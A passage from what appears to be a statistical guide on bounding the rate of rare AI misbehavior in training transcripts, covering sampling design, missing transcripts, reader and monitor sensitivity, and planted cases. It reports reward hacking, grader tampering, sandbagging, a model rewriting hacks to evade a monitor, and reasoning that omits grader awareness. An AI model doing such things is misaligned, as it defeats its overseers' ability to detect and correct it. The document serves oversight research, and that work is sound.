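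### Looking for several behaviors at once

Reviewers usually look for more than one behavior. Suppose they check for 20 and give each one they don't find an upper bound of 3/n. Each bound has a 5% chance of error. If all 20 behaviors occurred independently, each at a rate just above 3/n, the sample would miss at least one of them about 64% of the time, and the reviewers would report a bound that is too low.

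The usual correction divides the accepted error by the number of behaviors, M, which replaces 3/n with

ln(M/α) / n

For 20 behaviors at 95% confidence, ln(20/0.05) is 5.99, exactly twice the value for one behavior, so a target of 1 in 1,000 takes 5,989 transcripts instead of 2,995. The number of transcripts grows logarithmically with the number of behaviors, so 100 behaviors take about 2.5 times the reading for one, and 400 take 3 times. The correction works even if the behaviors tend to occur together, because the chance that at least one bound fails is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

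A reviewer can often avoid the extra reading by counting transcripts that contain any of the 20 behaviors. If none do, the combined rate is at most 3/n, and so is the rate of each behavior. With one such transcript, the combined bound is 4.7/n, still lower than the separate bound of 6.0/n. With two, it is 6.3/n, and separate bounds are better. The reviewer has to choose the method before reading, and the combined count is a good choice only when all the behaviors are likely to be very rare.

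Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study the separate bounds, focusing on the highest rate among all the categories that a sample has missed, such as bird species or cancer mutations. They warn against correcting only for the behaviors that the review did not find. If 20 behaviors all occur independently at rates just above 3/n, the sample will miss exactly one of them about 38% of the time. A reviewer who then corrected for only that one behavior would report an upper bound of 3/n, which is below its true rate.

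Colombi and colleagues offer a safe way to use the results. It replaces M with an effective number of behaviors, in which an unseen behavior counts in full and one that appeared often counts for little, and then adds a margin for error. This helps when many behaviors are common but does little for a list of rare failures, since a behavior that appeared in 1% of a sample of 5,000 transcripts would still count as about 0.92 of a behavior. The simple formula is good enough here. There is some reassurance for using it in their proof that no method valid in all cases can do fundamentally better than ln(K/α)/n, where K is the number of unseen behaviors.

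Their more important result is about behaviors that nobody listed in advance. If the number of possible kinds of misconduct has no limit, no formula that uses only the sample size and the confidence level can justify the claim that every kind missing from the sample, foreseen or not, is rare. Each kind has some small chance of being missed, and with enough kinds, at least one almost certainly will be.

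Colombi and colleagues get around this by using the average number of different behaviors that the reviewer records per transcript. If that average is 0.1 across 5,000 transcripts, their formula puts the rate of every unseen behavior below about 0.15%, or 7.5/n. A fixed list of about 90 behaviors would give the same bound, so the loss of precision from not writing a list is moderate. The reviewer must record everything of interest and recognize a new kind of misconduct on sight.

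Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, derived another bound of this kind to decide when to stop sampling a language model's answers to a question whose possible answers aren't known in advance. Their bound is the smallest rate u for which (1 − u)^n / u is no more than the accepted error. If the full 5% error is allowed for this bound, it is about 0.19% after 5,000 transcripts, or 9.3/n. That is higher than the bound from Colombi and colleagues, but it remains valid however often the reviewer checks, by an argument much like the one for a single behavior. The method assumes that each transcript gets exactly one label, so a reviewer would have to record only the most serious problem in each, and the bound would apply to those labels.

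Without such a bound, people tend to stop sampling when new discoveries become rare. Colombi and colleagues tested a standard version of this rule from ecology, which stops when the species already found account for an estimated 99% of all individuals. In one simulated community, it missed about 10% of the species common enough to matter. In another, with a long tail of rare species, it required far more sampling than their own rule. The combined share of everything unseen is therefore a poor guide to whether any one unseen thing is common.

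### Which episodes the result covers

A complete report of the clean review might read: "In a random sample of 500 episodes from this run's coding tasks, we found no case of grader tampering, as defined before the review. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate across all the run's coding episodes is 0.60%." The phrase "across all the run's coding episodes" is easy to leave out, but without it the bound seems to apply to the model in general.

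Vatsa and Eiers say their agent's 1.7% figure applies only if future conversations come from the same distribution as the ones they collected. When the mix of tasks changes, they write, "the count starts again". Their test figure of 0.2% came from the same benchmark as the training conversations, with language models playing the customers, and they note that real customers may vary more.

The change from training to deployment is much larger than that. Training episodes come from many successive versions of the model, which work on tasks the developer chose and have their results scored by a grader. Users have the final version, ask for things that were not in the training set, and usually have no grader. Some behaviors may become rarer because there is no test to exploit, while others, such as hiding a known problem from the user, may become more common.

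Suppose that 10% of user requests resemble the sampled coding tasks closely enough for the 0.6% bound to apply to them. The sample contains no information about the other 90%, so based on the sample alone, the overall rate in deployment could be anything from zero to just over 90%. A rate near 90% is implausible, but the reasons for doubting it must come from outside the 500 transcripts. A developer who wants a bound on behavior in deployment has to sample from deployment.

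## Drawing a sample to which the formula applies

Every bound so far depends on (1 − p)^n, the chance that n transcripts are all clean. That formula holds when the reviewer draws the transcripts at random from the whole set of episodes. If the reviewer chooses them some other way, 300 clean transcripts may give no tighter a bound than ten would, or no bound at all.

### Why random selection is enough

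In a simple random sample, every set of n transcripts has the same chance of selection. The first transcript drawn shows the behavior with probability p, because p is the share of episodes that show it. This holds whether the cases are scattered across the run or all come from one faulty task. Each clean transcript drawn and set aside slightly raises the chance that the next one shows the behavior, so the chance of drawing n clean transcripts is at most (1 − p)^n.

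The formula requires independence only in how transcripts are selected, which a random number generator provides. The training episodes themselves can be related, and thousands of them may share a task, a grader and a flaw. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, tested this point on a simulated population of 10 million units in 100 groups. An effect ran in one direction in half the groups and the opposite direction in the rest, so members of a group were strongly alike. The researchers drew about 1% of the units completely at random and repeated this 10,000 times. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignored the groups, were accurate, while intervals adjusted for grouping were much too wide.

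Reading whichever transcripts are at hand gives no such guarantee. If tampering with the grader takes many steps, a reviewer who reads the 3,000 shortest transcripts will find them all clean, no matter how common tampering is. The highest-scoring transcripts are a better place to look for reward hacking, and finding none there is somewhat reassuring. But how reassuring it is depends on how likely hacks are to score well, which 3/n does not measure.

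The Irish audit regulator's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (IAASA, 2022) requires financial auditors to select a sample randomly if they will evaluate it with probability theory. It rules out "haphazard" selection, even when the auditor tries to avoid bias. It also warns against reading a block of consecutive items, such as the latest 3,000 in a list, because neighbors tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere. Taking every 500th item after a random start is acceptable if the list has no pattern that lines up with that interval. In a training log where every batch holds 500 episodes ordered by task type in the same way, this method would select the same type every time.

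Choosing transcripts deliberately is still useful for finding problems. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest looking at transcripts with error messages, transcripts close to a length limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. They add that such exploration cannot provide rigorous evidence by itself. A reviewer can read transcripts chosen both deliberately and at random, as long as only the randomly drawn ones count toward n.

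*SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a convenient way to draw the sample. Its commercial system estimates how many of a business's records match a plain-language description by scoring a random sample of at most 1,000. The system uses a seeded hash function to turn each record's identifier into an unpredictable number, then keeps the 1,000 records with the smallest numbers. The same seed always produces the same sample, so nobody can redraw to get rid of an unlucky one. A transcript reviewer who fixes the seed before reading gets the same protection, and can enlarge a planned sample by adding the transcripts with the next-smallest numbers.

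### When the sample comes in clusters

Suppose a run uses 1,000 task environments, each with its own tasks, tools and grader, and each producing the same number of episodes. Ten of the graders have a flaw, and the model exploits it in every episode they grade, so the behavior's overall rate is 1 in 100 episodes.

A reviewer who draws 300 episodes at random from the whole run will miss the behavior 5% of the time, as the formula predicts. To avoid learning how hundreds of environments work, another reviewer picks 10 environments at random and reads 30 episodes from each. This reviewer also reads 300 episodes, but can find the behavior only if at least one of the 10 environments is flawed, and about 90% of the time none is. Reading 3,000 episodes from each environment instead of 30 would not lower that 90%.

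The loss is smaller when the behavior is less concentrated. In every row of this table, the overall rate is 1 in 100.

| Where the behavior occurs | Chance that 300 random episodes miss it | Chance that 30 episodes from each of 10 random environments miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Every episode in 10 environments | 5% | 90% |
| Half of episodes in 20 environments | 5% | 82% |
| 1 in 10 episodes in 100 environments | 5% | 36% |
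| 1 in 100 episodes in all 1,000 environments | 5% | 5% |

The middle column is the same in every row, so a reviewer who draws a simple random sample does not need to know where the behavior is.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. It is the variance of an estimate from the sample as drawn, divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual formula for groups of equal size:

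design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of transcripts read per environment. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike episodes from the same environment are. It ranges from 0 (no more alike than any two episodes in the run) to 1 (all the same). Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn transcripts that would be equally informative.

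In the first row of the table, ρ is 1 and m is 30, so the design effect is 30 and the 300 transcripts provide as much information as 10 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same extreme for groups of related test questions, where a perfectly correlated group acts as a single observation. The bound to report is therefore the exact 95% upper bound for 10 clean observations, which is 25.9%. Even after 10 clean environments, about a quarter of all the environments could still be faulty.

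For weaker correlations, the design effect only roughly predicts the chance of a clean review, because it measures variance. In the third row, ρ is about 0.09, which gives a design effect of 3.6 and an effective sample size of about 82. A random sample of 82 transcripts would miss the behavior about 44% of the time, while the sample in that row would miss it 36% of the time.

A clean sample also can't be used to estimate ρ, because when every transcript has the same result, there is no variation to compare within and between environments. Under a US standard for health statistics, described in a presentation published by FCSM, a federal committee on statistical methods, analysts should use the plain sample size when the count is zero and flag the result for a statistician to review. The flag matters because the plain sample size would give an upper bound of 1% for the 300 clustered transcripts,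 instead of 26%. Unless earlier runs provide a trustworthy value of ρ, the safe course is to assume that it is 1 and use the number of environments as the sample size.

### Several attempts at one prompt

Reinforcement learning also produces small clusters, because the model attempts each prompt many times. The attempts share a task, a grader and usually a version of the model, so if the grader accepts an empty file as a solution, several attempts may well exploit that. A reviewer who picks 100 prompts at random and reads all eight attempts at each has read 800 transcripts, but they may provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples answers to the same question as a group, because treating them as independent understates the error.

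Whether repeated runs count in full toward the sample size depends on the claim. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues ran each of the 40 cybersecurity tasks in Cybench 10 times, producing 400 transcripts. Suppose a reader found no case of some behavior in them. If the claim is about further attempts at the same 40 tasks, the sample size is 400 and the upper bound on the behavior's rate is 0.75%. If the claim is about cybersecurity tasks in general, and the 40 are a random sample of those, the safe sample size is 40 and the bound is about 7%. Abadie and colleagues explain that a correction for sampling in groups is necessary because the population contains groups that are not in the sample.

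The remedy is to read fewer transcripts per prompt and cover more prompts. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* describes a national health survey whose planners similarly concluded that they should sample fewer people per area and cover more areas. They expected people within an area to be only slightly alike, with ρ between 0.005 and 0.036, but at 50 people per area the higher value still gives a design effect of 2.8. With one transcript per prompt, m is 1 and the design effect is 1 whatever ρ is. If some prompts had more attempts than others, each prompt's chance of selection needs to be proportional to its number of attempts. A simple random sample of transcripts from the whole run needs no correction, even if it happens to include two attempts at the same prompt.

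### When the behavior appears late in training

Suppose the model discovers a trick near the end of training. It never uses the trick in the first 95% of episodes and uses it in 1 of every 100 episodes after that. The rate over the whole run is 1 in 2,000.

A random sample of 3,000 transcripts from the whole run includes about 150 from the last 5% and misses the trick 22% of the time, while a random sample of only 300 from the last 5% misses it 5% of the time. The larger sample's upper bound of 1 in 1,000 is still true for the whole run, but a developer about to release the model probably cares more about the final versions than about an average that includes discarded ones.

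The second reviewer in the example already knew where to look. A reviewer without that knowledge can divide the run into 20 stages with equal numbers of episodes and draw 299 transcripts from each, for a total of 5,980. Each stage then has its own upper bound of 1%. The total is almost the same as the 5,990 transcripts that a simple random sample needs to have a 95% chance of catching the trick.

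### Bounds for parts of a run

Statisticians call such parts strata. They might be stages of training, types of task or individual environments, and some real training faults have affected only one stratum. **A separate bound for each stratum requires 3/p transcripts from that stratum.** Likewise, under IAASA's rules for auditing accounts, an auditor can project the results from one stratum only to the items in that stratum.

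If a reviewer divides 3,000 transcripts equally among 10 equal strata and finds nothing, the upper bound is 0.1% for the whole run but 1% for each stratum. To get 0.1% for each stratum, the reviewer has to read about 30,000 transcripts. To claim that all 10 bounds are true at once, the reviewer also has to apply the correction for several behaviors, with M as the number of strata, which raises the 3 to 5.3.

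Dividing the sample among strata in proportion to their size keeps the bound for the whole run valid. The chance of a clean result is then the product of the strata's separate chances. For a given overall rate p, this product is highest, at (1 − p)^n, when the behavior is equally common in every stratum. Any difference in rates between strata lowers the chance of a clean result.

Reading some parts of the run more heavily than others is more dangerous. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 transcripts from the last 5% of training and 300 from the first 95%, and all are clean. Pooling them to report a bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, for the whole run would be a mistake, because almost all the episodes are in the part the reviewer sampled thinly. A behavior that occurs in 0.9% of those episodes would be absent from the 300 transcripts about 7% of the time.

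A safe bound for the whole run assumes the reviewer read every stratum as thinly as the least-read one. To calculate it, the reviewer divides the number of transcripts read in each stratum by that stratum's share of the run, then uses the smallest result as the sample size in the rule of three. Here the results are 300/0.95, or about 316, and 300/0.05, or 6,000, so the bound is 3/316, or 0.95%.

### Transcripts that are missing or unreadable

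A reviewer draws from a list of transcripts, and that list may be missing episodes from the run. Episodes can crash before the log is saved, hit a length limit, or produce a file too long for the reading tool. These losses are probably related to the model's behavior, so the reviewer can't safely ignore them. Tampering with a grader can crash it, and a long episode gives the model more opportunities to misbehave.

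Suppose 2% of episodes hit a length limit and the logging system drops them. The behavior occurs in 1 in 10 of those episodes and nowhere else, so its rate in the run is 0.2%. No sample from the remaining transcripts will contain the behavior. A reviewer who reads 3,000 of them will report an upper bound of 0.1% for the run, which is half the true rate, and reading more of them would not reveal the mistake.

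Ordinary data cleaning can create this gap. Dubois and colleagues filtered out empty and incomplete runs when they prepared their example database. They say the decision to filter should depend on the purpose, and filtering may be reasonable for checking a capability score. For a clean review, however, it removes some of the episodes that most need reading.

Some transcripts lack part of the episode. *Transect* (2026), a package for analyzing records of AI agents, builds transcripts from the activity "recoverable from the source". If the model delegated work to a second agent and the system never logged that agent's actions, the transcript can look complete and free of the behavior. When the missing part could contain the behavior, the reviewer should treat the transcript as unreadable.

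Election auditors face the same problem with paper ballots, which they draw using a list of containers and the number of ballots in each. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) points out that when such a list omits ballots, the audit can never observe the errors on them. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, solved this using only an upper limit on the true number of ballots. The auditors draw random numbers up to that limit, and whenever a number leads to no ballot, they count it as a ballot with the worst possible votes. They do not need to know how many ballots are missing, because the missing ones turn up in the draw in proportion to their number.

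This method works for transcripts too. A developer can usually calculate the number of episodes from the training settings by multiplying the number of batches by the episodes per batch. The reviewer draws numbers up to that total and counts each one that has no readable transcript as a case. If 2 of 3,000 draws have no readable transcript and the rest are clean, the upper bound is 6.3/3,000, or 0.21%, instead of the 0.1% it would be with no cases.

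If the developer knows the missing share exactly, the reviewer can add it to the bound. With 1% of episodes missing, 3,000 clean transcripts from the rest give an upper bound of about 1.1% for the whole run. Reading 30,000 clean transcripts lowers it only to 1.01%. A developer who wants a bound of 1 in 1,000 for every episode therefore has to lose fewer than 1 in 1,000 transcripts, or limit the claim to the episodes with readable transcripts.

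Auditing standards are similarly strict about items that cannot be examined. Under the Irish standard and the UK version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), an auditor who cannot examine a selected item, for example because the paperwork is lost, must count it as a failure. The auditor may choose a replacement only when the test does not apply to the item, as with a bank check that the company properly voided. For transcripts, the equivalent is an episode outside the set under review, such as a writing task included by mistake in a list of coding tasks. An older standard from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, lets auditors leave an item unexamined if counting it as an error would not change their conclusion. A transcript reviewer can use that exemption if they planned a sample large enough to allow for one case, such as 4,742 transcripts for a target of 1 in 1,000.

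Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues chose a more lenient rule for SignalCount. When no record in the sample appears to match, the system uses the 90% version of the rule of three, 2.303/n, which is 0.23% for 1,000 records. But it never reports an upper limit below 1%, so for samples of more than 230 records the reported limit is higher than the formula gives. The system gives no answer if it has scored fewer than 100 records (unless the whole set is smaller than that and it has scored them all), or if it has lost more than 20% of the sample. It treats the lost records as missing at random.

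Under this rule, the system could draw 1,000 records, lose 200, find no matches in the other 800, and report a rate of at most 1%. But if the lost records differ from the rest, as many as 20% of the sample could match. That risk may be acceptable for a quick estimate of how many customers fit a description, but not for a check for grader tampering, which may itself cause transcripts to go missing. A reviewer should use a refusal rule too, but set the limit on losses well below the target rate, or count every loss as a case.

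SignalCount handles partial failures more strictly. It reads documents in parallel batches and discards the whole read if any batch fails, because the surviving documents would come disproportionately from the batches that finished. It also shuffles the documents before applying a limit on total size, so that the limit removes a random subset. A reviewer who might run out of time likewise needs to read transcripts in random order, rather than shortest first, so that the finished part is a random sample.

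### Checking someone else's sample

These questions help to decide whether the formula applies to a clean review that someone else has reported:

- Which episodes could the reviewers have drawn, and does their claim go beyond them?
- Did a random number generator choose the transcripts, and did the reviewers fix the seed before reading?
- Did they draw single episodes from the whole set? If they picked environments or prompts first, use the number of environments or prompts as n, unless they covered all of them.
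- If they state a bound for one environment or stage of training, did they read 3/p transcripts from that part?
- If they read some parts more heavily than others, did they base the overall bound on the most thinly read part?
- Does the number of transcripts on the list match an independent count of the episodes?
- How many of the selected transcripts were missing or unreadable? If the reviewers replaced them with readable ones, the bound covers only readable transcripts.

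## Allowing for cases that readers miss

The formulas so far assume that readers recognize the behavior in every transcript they read that contains it, but readers sometimes miss it. In the false theorem example, the only sign of concealment was a counterexample in the middle of the model's reasoning, which a tired reader could easily skip. That reader would count the transcript as clean, and the upper bound would be too low.

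### Correcting the formula

Sensitivity, s, is the chance that a reader recognizes the behavior in a transcript that contains it. If a randomly drawn transcript contains the behavior with probability p, the reader finds a case in it with probability s × p. The chance that the reader finds no cases in n such transcripts is (1 − s × p)^n.

The rest of the derivation is the same as before, with s × p in place of p. The sample size is

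n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − s × p), or about 3/(s × p) at 95% confidence

and the upper bound after n clean transcripts is

p = (1 − α^(1/n)) / s, or about 3/(s × n)

| Sensitivity | Transcripts needed for a target of 1 in 1,000 | 95% upper bound after 3,000 clean transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 0.10% |
| 0.9 | 3,328 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5,990 | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 29,956 | 1.0% |
| 0 | No number is enough | 100% |

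Missing one case in ten makes little difference. Missing half of them doubles the number of transcripts to read. If a reviewer ignores these misses and stops at 2,995 transcripts, the chance of a clean review at the target rate is 22% instead of 5%. In the last row, every review is clean whatever the true rate, so reading more transcripts doesn't help.

The s in the formula is an average over the cases in the run. If half the cases are blatant and the reader spots all of those but only one in five of the rest, s is 0.6.

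A second reader raises s, but reading new transcripts is usually a better use of the time. Two independent readers who each catch half the cases will together catch 75%, so reading 1,000 transcripts twice gives as much information as reading 750 perfectly. Reading 2,000 transcripts once takes the same effort and gives as much information as reading 1,000 perfectly.

### Borrowing from tests on animals

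Veterinarians worked out this correction because a country that exports cattle may have to show that its herds are free of a disease with a blood test that misses some infected animals. When Cameron and Baldock wrote *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (1998), most such surveys assumed a perfect test, an infinite population, or both. They called these assumptions "virtually always invalid" and derived an exact formula that needs neither.

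The simpler formula above, for large populations, appears in Sergeant's *Important formulae for surveillance* (2012). APHIS, the animal health agency of the US Department of Agriculture, uses a closely related formula. Its *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables* gives a sample of 33 animals for detecting a disease present in 10% of a large herd, using a test that catches 86% of infections. The formula above gives 33.3, which rounds up to 34. A perfect test would need 29 animals.

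APHIS applies sensitivity to the whole testing process, including collecting and shipping the specimen, and transcript reviewers should do the same. Skimming lowers s, as does viewing software that cuts off long outputs. When a process has several steps, Sergeant multiplies their sensitivities. If a reviewer skims every transcript, picks out 80% of the real cases for a full reading, and recognizes 90% of those, s is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

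Both formulas also assume no false positives. That assumption is easier to meet with transcripts than with blood tests, because a colleague can reread anything the first reader flags. But APHIS warns that extra checks to remove false positives reduce sensitivity. A colleague who dismisses one real case in ten lowers s by a tenth.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

Experiments on visual search suggest that testing readers on a set in which half the transcripts are real cases would overestimate their sensitivity, s. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Sensitivity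 on the same task fell from 0.93 to 0.70.

Other researchers have since found this prevalence effect in searches of X-rayed baggage, mammograms and road scenes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people leaned strongly toward answering "absent", but their ability to tell a target from a non-target did not reliably change. Psychologists also call that ability "sensitivity", but the s in this section falls whenever readers report fewer of the true cases, whatever the reason. The researchers found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than their average.

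People miss very rare targets even more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection falls with the logarithm of a target's frequency. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A transcript reader with a sensitivity of 0.27 would need to read about 11,100 transcripts, instead of 2,995, for a target rate of 1 in 1,000.

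All of this evidence concerns images, which people judge quickly. In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), participants took about three seconds to decide that a display had no target. Reading a transcript takes minutes, and recognizing a case may require following an argument.

Some causes of the effect probably carry over to reading better than others. Pressing the "absent" key out of habit is unlikely to be much of a problem for someone who spends five minutes on each decision. Inattention is more worrying. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. A reviewer's mind could easily wander by the 400th uneventful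 transcript.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward answering "absent" when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, since most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Transcript reviewers rarely get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how often they miss cases. The image studies are good reason to doubt that s is 1, but we can't use them to estimate s for transcript reviewers.

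### Automated readers

Monitors miss cases too. Measuring how many they miss requires transcripts in which the cases are already known, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT. It contains 10,919 transcripts of models working on software and research tasks.

To find reward hacking, METR's staff searched existing transcripts for anomalous scores and suspicious keywords, with some help from automated classification. A person reviewed every candidate before it entered the dataset, which has 103 unprompted examples. The staff found almost no natural sandbagging, so they instructed models to produce it and related behavior in 1,505 runs. They then had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the reasoning, because it would have made the cases obvious. People reviewed 2,690 transcripts, including 1,014 benign ones, and METR tested its monitors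 on this set.

Each monitor was a language model prompted to score transcripts from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of benign transcripts. At that false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Using those figures as s would change 3/n to 3.4/n for reward hacking and 3.8/n for sandbagging.

The first figure is imprecise, because with only about 100 examples an observed 87% could come from a true sensitivity of about 81%. More seriously, the 87% describes hacks that another method had already found, because a hack that produced an ordinary score, contained none of the keywords and escaped the classifier had little chance of getting into the dataset. The weakness of the prompted sandbagging examples is that many are obvious.

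Monitors can also miss obvious cases. One monitor gave a score of 0 to a run in which the model had tampered with the clock that timed its code, with the explanation that the model had not manipulated the timing. METR considers good performance on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran a key component of the monitoring system used while training Claude Mythos Preview on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component detected about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue had they emerged in training. Some of the hacks it missed could pass for ordinary work.

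The 90% is a share of hacks, not of transcripts, so it doesn't justify setting s = 0.9 in the formula. One hack can appear in many transcripts, and it counts as detected if the monitor flags enough of them. Suppose there are ten hacks with 100 transcripts each, and the threshold is 20 flags per hack. A monitor that flags 30 transcripts for each of nine hacks and 5 for the tenth detects 90% of the hacks, but its sensitivity is only 27.5%. If it flags 95 transcripts for each of the nine instead, it still detects 90% of the hacks, but its sensitivity is 86%.

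A follow-up test shows that sensitivity can fall without changing the headline share. Anthropic took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably detected and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be less noticeable. After one attempt, detection rates had fallen by between 1% and 60%, but none of the hacks had dropped below the threshold, so the headline share would have stayed the same. When the model could make up to 50 edits per hack and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks did drop below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second setting unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

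The share of hacks recognized is a sensible measure for Anthropic's purpose, because a trick that spreads through a training run will appear in thousands of episodes, and a monitor that recognizes 30% of them will flag many. But a person reading a sample may have only one case to recognize.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

The most direct way to measure a reader's sensitivity is to hide known cases among the transcripts and count how many the reader finds. Airports test their screeners this way. Their X-ray software adds images of weapons to the scans of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.

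Even if the reader finds every planted case, s can be below 1, just as p can be above zero after a clean review. When the reader finds all k planted cases, the 95% lower bound on s is 0.05^(1/k), which is 0.905 for 30 out of 30. The rule of three gives about the same result, since with no misses in 30 planted cases, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/30.

| Planted cases found | 95% lower bound on s |
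|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 30 of 30 | 0.90 |
| 29 of 30 | 0.85 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.76 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

The planted cases should appear at random positions in the review itself, and the reader should not know which they are. In a separate test with many cases, the reader would expect to find them and would probably do better than in the real review. Mixing them in keeps the reader's expectations the same for planted and real cases. The planted transcripts don't count toward n, and the cases found in them don't count as findings.

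Planting cases may also help readers find more of the real ones. Becker and colleagues mixed displays containing known targets into a search for rare targets, and gave feedback after each known target. In an experiment with two kinds of target, participants found 76% of the rare targets in the ordinary displays, up from 68%.

The benefit was limited to the kind of target the researchers had planted. In another experiment, participants searched for the letters T and O, and for some of them every planted target was the same letter. Those participants got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because the planted targets drew people's gaze toward similar shapes.

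If transcripts work the same way, a reader who keeps seeing planted examples of grader tampering will become good at spotting it, and the measured s will be too high for sandbagging. A review of several behaviors therefore needs planted cases of each and a separate s for each. Thirty copies of one trick are also a poor test, because a reader who knows the trick will find all of them. The reviewer should collect varied cases, including some that were hard to find the first time.

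Invented cases need checking for giveaways, such as an unusual file format or a mention of the instruction to misbehave. METR had to edit out such mentions. Cases from earlier runs avoid this problem but, like the examples in MALT, include only those that somebody found.

### Combining two uncertain numbers

The corrected bound, 3/(s × n), treats s as known. If a reviewer has only a lower bound on s, the sample may happen to contain too few cases, and the reader may also have caught more of the planted cases than they usually would. If each of these errors has a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one could be nearly 10%.

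The simple solution is to split the 5%, as in a review with a planned second chance, so that the total chance of error is still at most 5%. Allowing 2.5% for each, the lower bound on s after finding 30 of 30 planted cases is 0.025^(1/30), or 0.884. The upper bound on the behavior's rate is then

p = (1 − 0.025^(1/n)) / 0.884, or about 4.2/n

After 3,000 clean transcripts, this gives 0.14%.

| Planted cases found | 97.5% lower bound on s | Transcripts needed for a target of 1 in 1,000 |
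|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.69 | 5,333 |
| 30 of 30 | 0.88 | 4,170 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.73 | 5,020 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.96 | 3,826 |

If the reader finds every planted case, planting 30 cases instead of 10 reduces the required sample by more than 1,100 transcripts, so a few hours spent preparing cases can save many times as many hours of reading. Planting 100 instead of 30 reduces the sample by about 340 more.

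An even split is easy to explain, but an uneven one can require less reading. With 30 planted cases, allowing 0.5% for s and 4.5% for the sample reduces the number of transcripts to read from 4,170 to 3,699. The reviewer has to choose both the split and the confidence level before reading.

Veterinary researchers have another approach, which gives s a probability distribution instead of a single worst-case value. Johnson, Su and colleagues (2004) developed a Bayesian sample-size calculation that does this and compared it with Cameron and Baldock's method on an example of foot-and-mouth disease. Green, in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, describes a calculator that accepts an estimate of s and the number of known cases behind it. A distribution uses the information about s more fully, but the answer depends on which distribution is chosen,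 and the guarantee is no longer that of an ordinary confidence level. Splitting the error is also simpler, since it needs only a spreadsheet.

### Behavior that leaves no trace in the text

Every planted case is visible to at least the person who planted it. The method therefore cannot measure how often readers miss behavior that never appears in the transcript, for which s is zero.

How much readers miss when they can't see a model's reasoning depends on the behavior. METR hid the models' reasoning from its monitors and found that it made little difference for reward hacking, although few of the examples had visible reasoning to hide. Exploiting a grader usually requires an action that shows up in the model's code or tool calls. Hiding the reasoning did make the monitors worse at detecting sandbagging, where a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. METR expects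 that some sandbagging is impossible to detect in a single transcript, even with the reasoning included.

The reasoning text is an incomplete record of what the model was thinking. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports on "unverbalized grader awareness in training transcripts", meaning that the model took account of a grader without saying so. The card covers this among its analyses of the model's internal activity, because someone reading a transcript sees only the words. If reviewers find no mention of a grader in a sample of transcripts, they therefore can't put a bound on how often the model thought about its score without saying so.

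Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate picture of how the model reasons. It does argue that a complicated plan should leave some trace in the text, because a model needs written reasoning to work through a long chain of steps, though a simple consideration may not. In one test, Anthropic paraphrased a model's reasoning on mathematics problems and the model performed no worse, which suggests that the original wording did not contain a hidden code.

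Training can weaken even this protection. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Rewarding a model based on its reasoning could teach it to leave out whatever scores badly. Anthropic does not know how much the error affected the model.

A reviewer can estimate the effect of invisible cases only by assuming how common they are. If half of all cases leave no trace in the transcript, the 0.14% bound from 3,000 transcripts and 30 planted cases becomes 0.28%, and if nine in ten leave no trace, it becomes 1.4%. The transcripts contain no information about which assumption is right, so it is safer to define the behavior by what a reader could see. A reader can check a transcript for whether the model edited the grader's files, but a bound on how often the model intended to deceive the grader needs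 evidence from outside the text.

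## Comparing the sample with the size of a training run

Every bound so far has been a rate. A developer who learns that at most 0.1% of episodes involve grader tampering may also want to know how many episodes that could be, which depends on the size of the run.

### How many episodes a run contains

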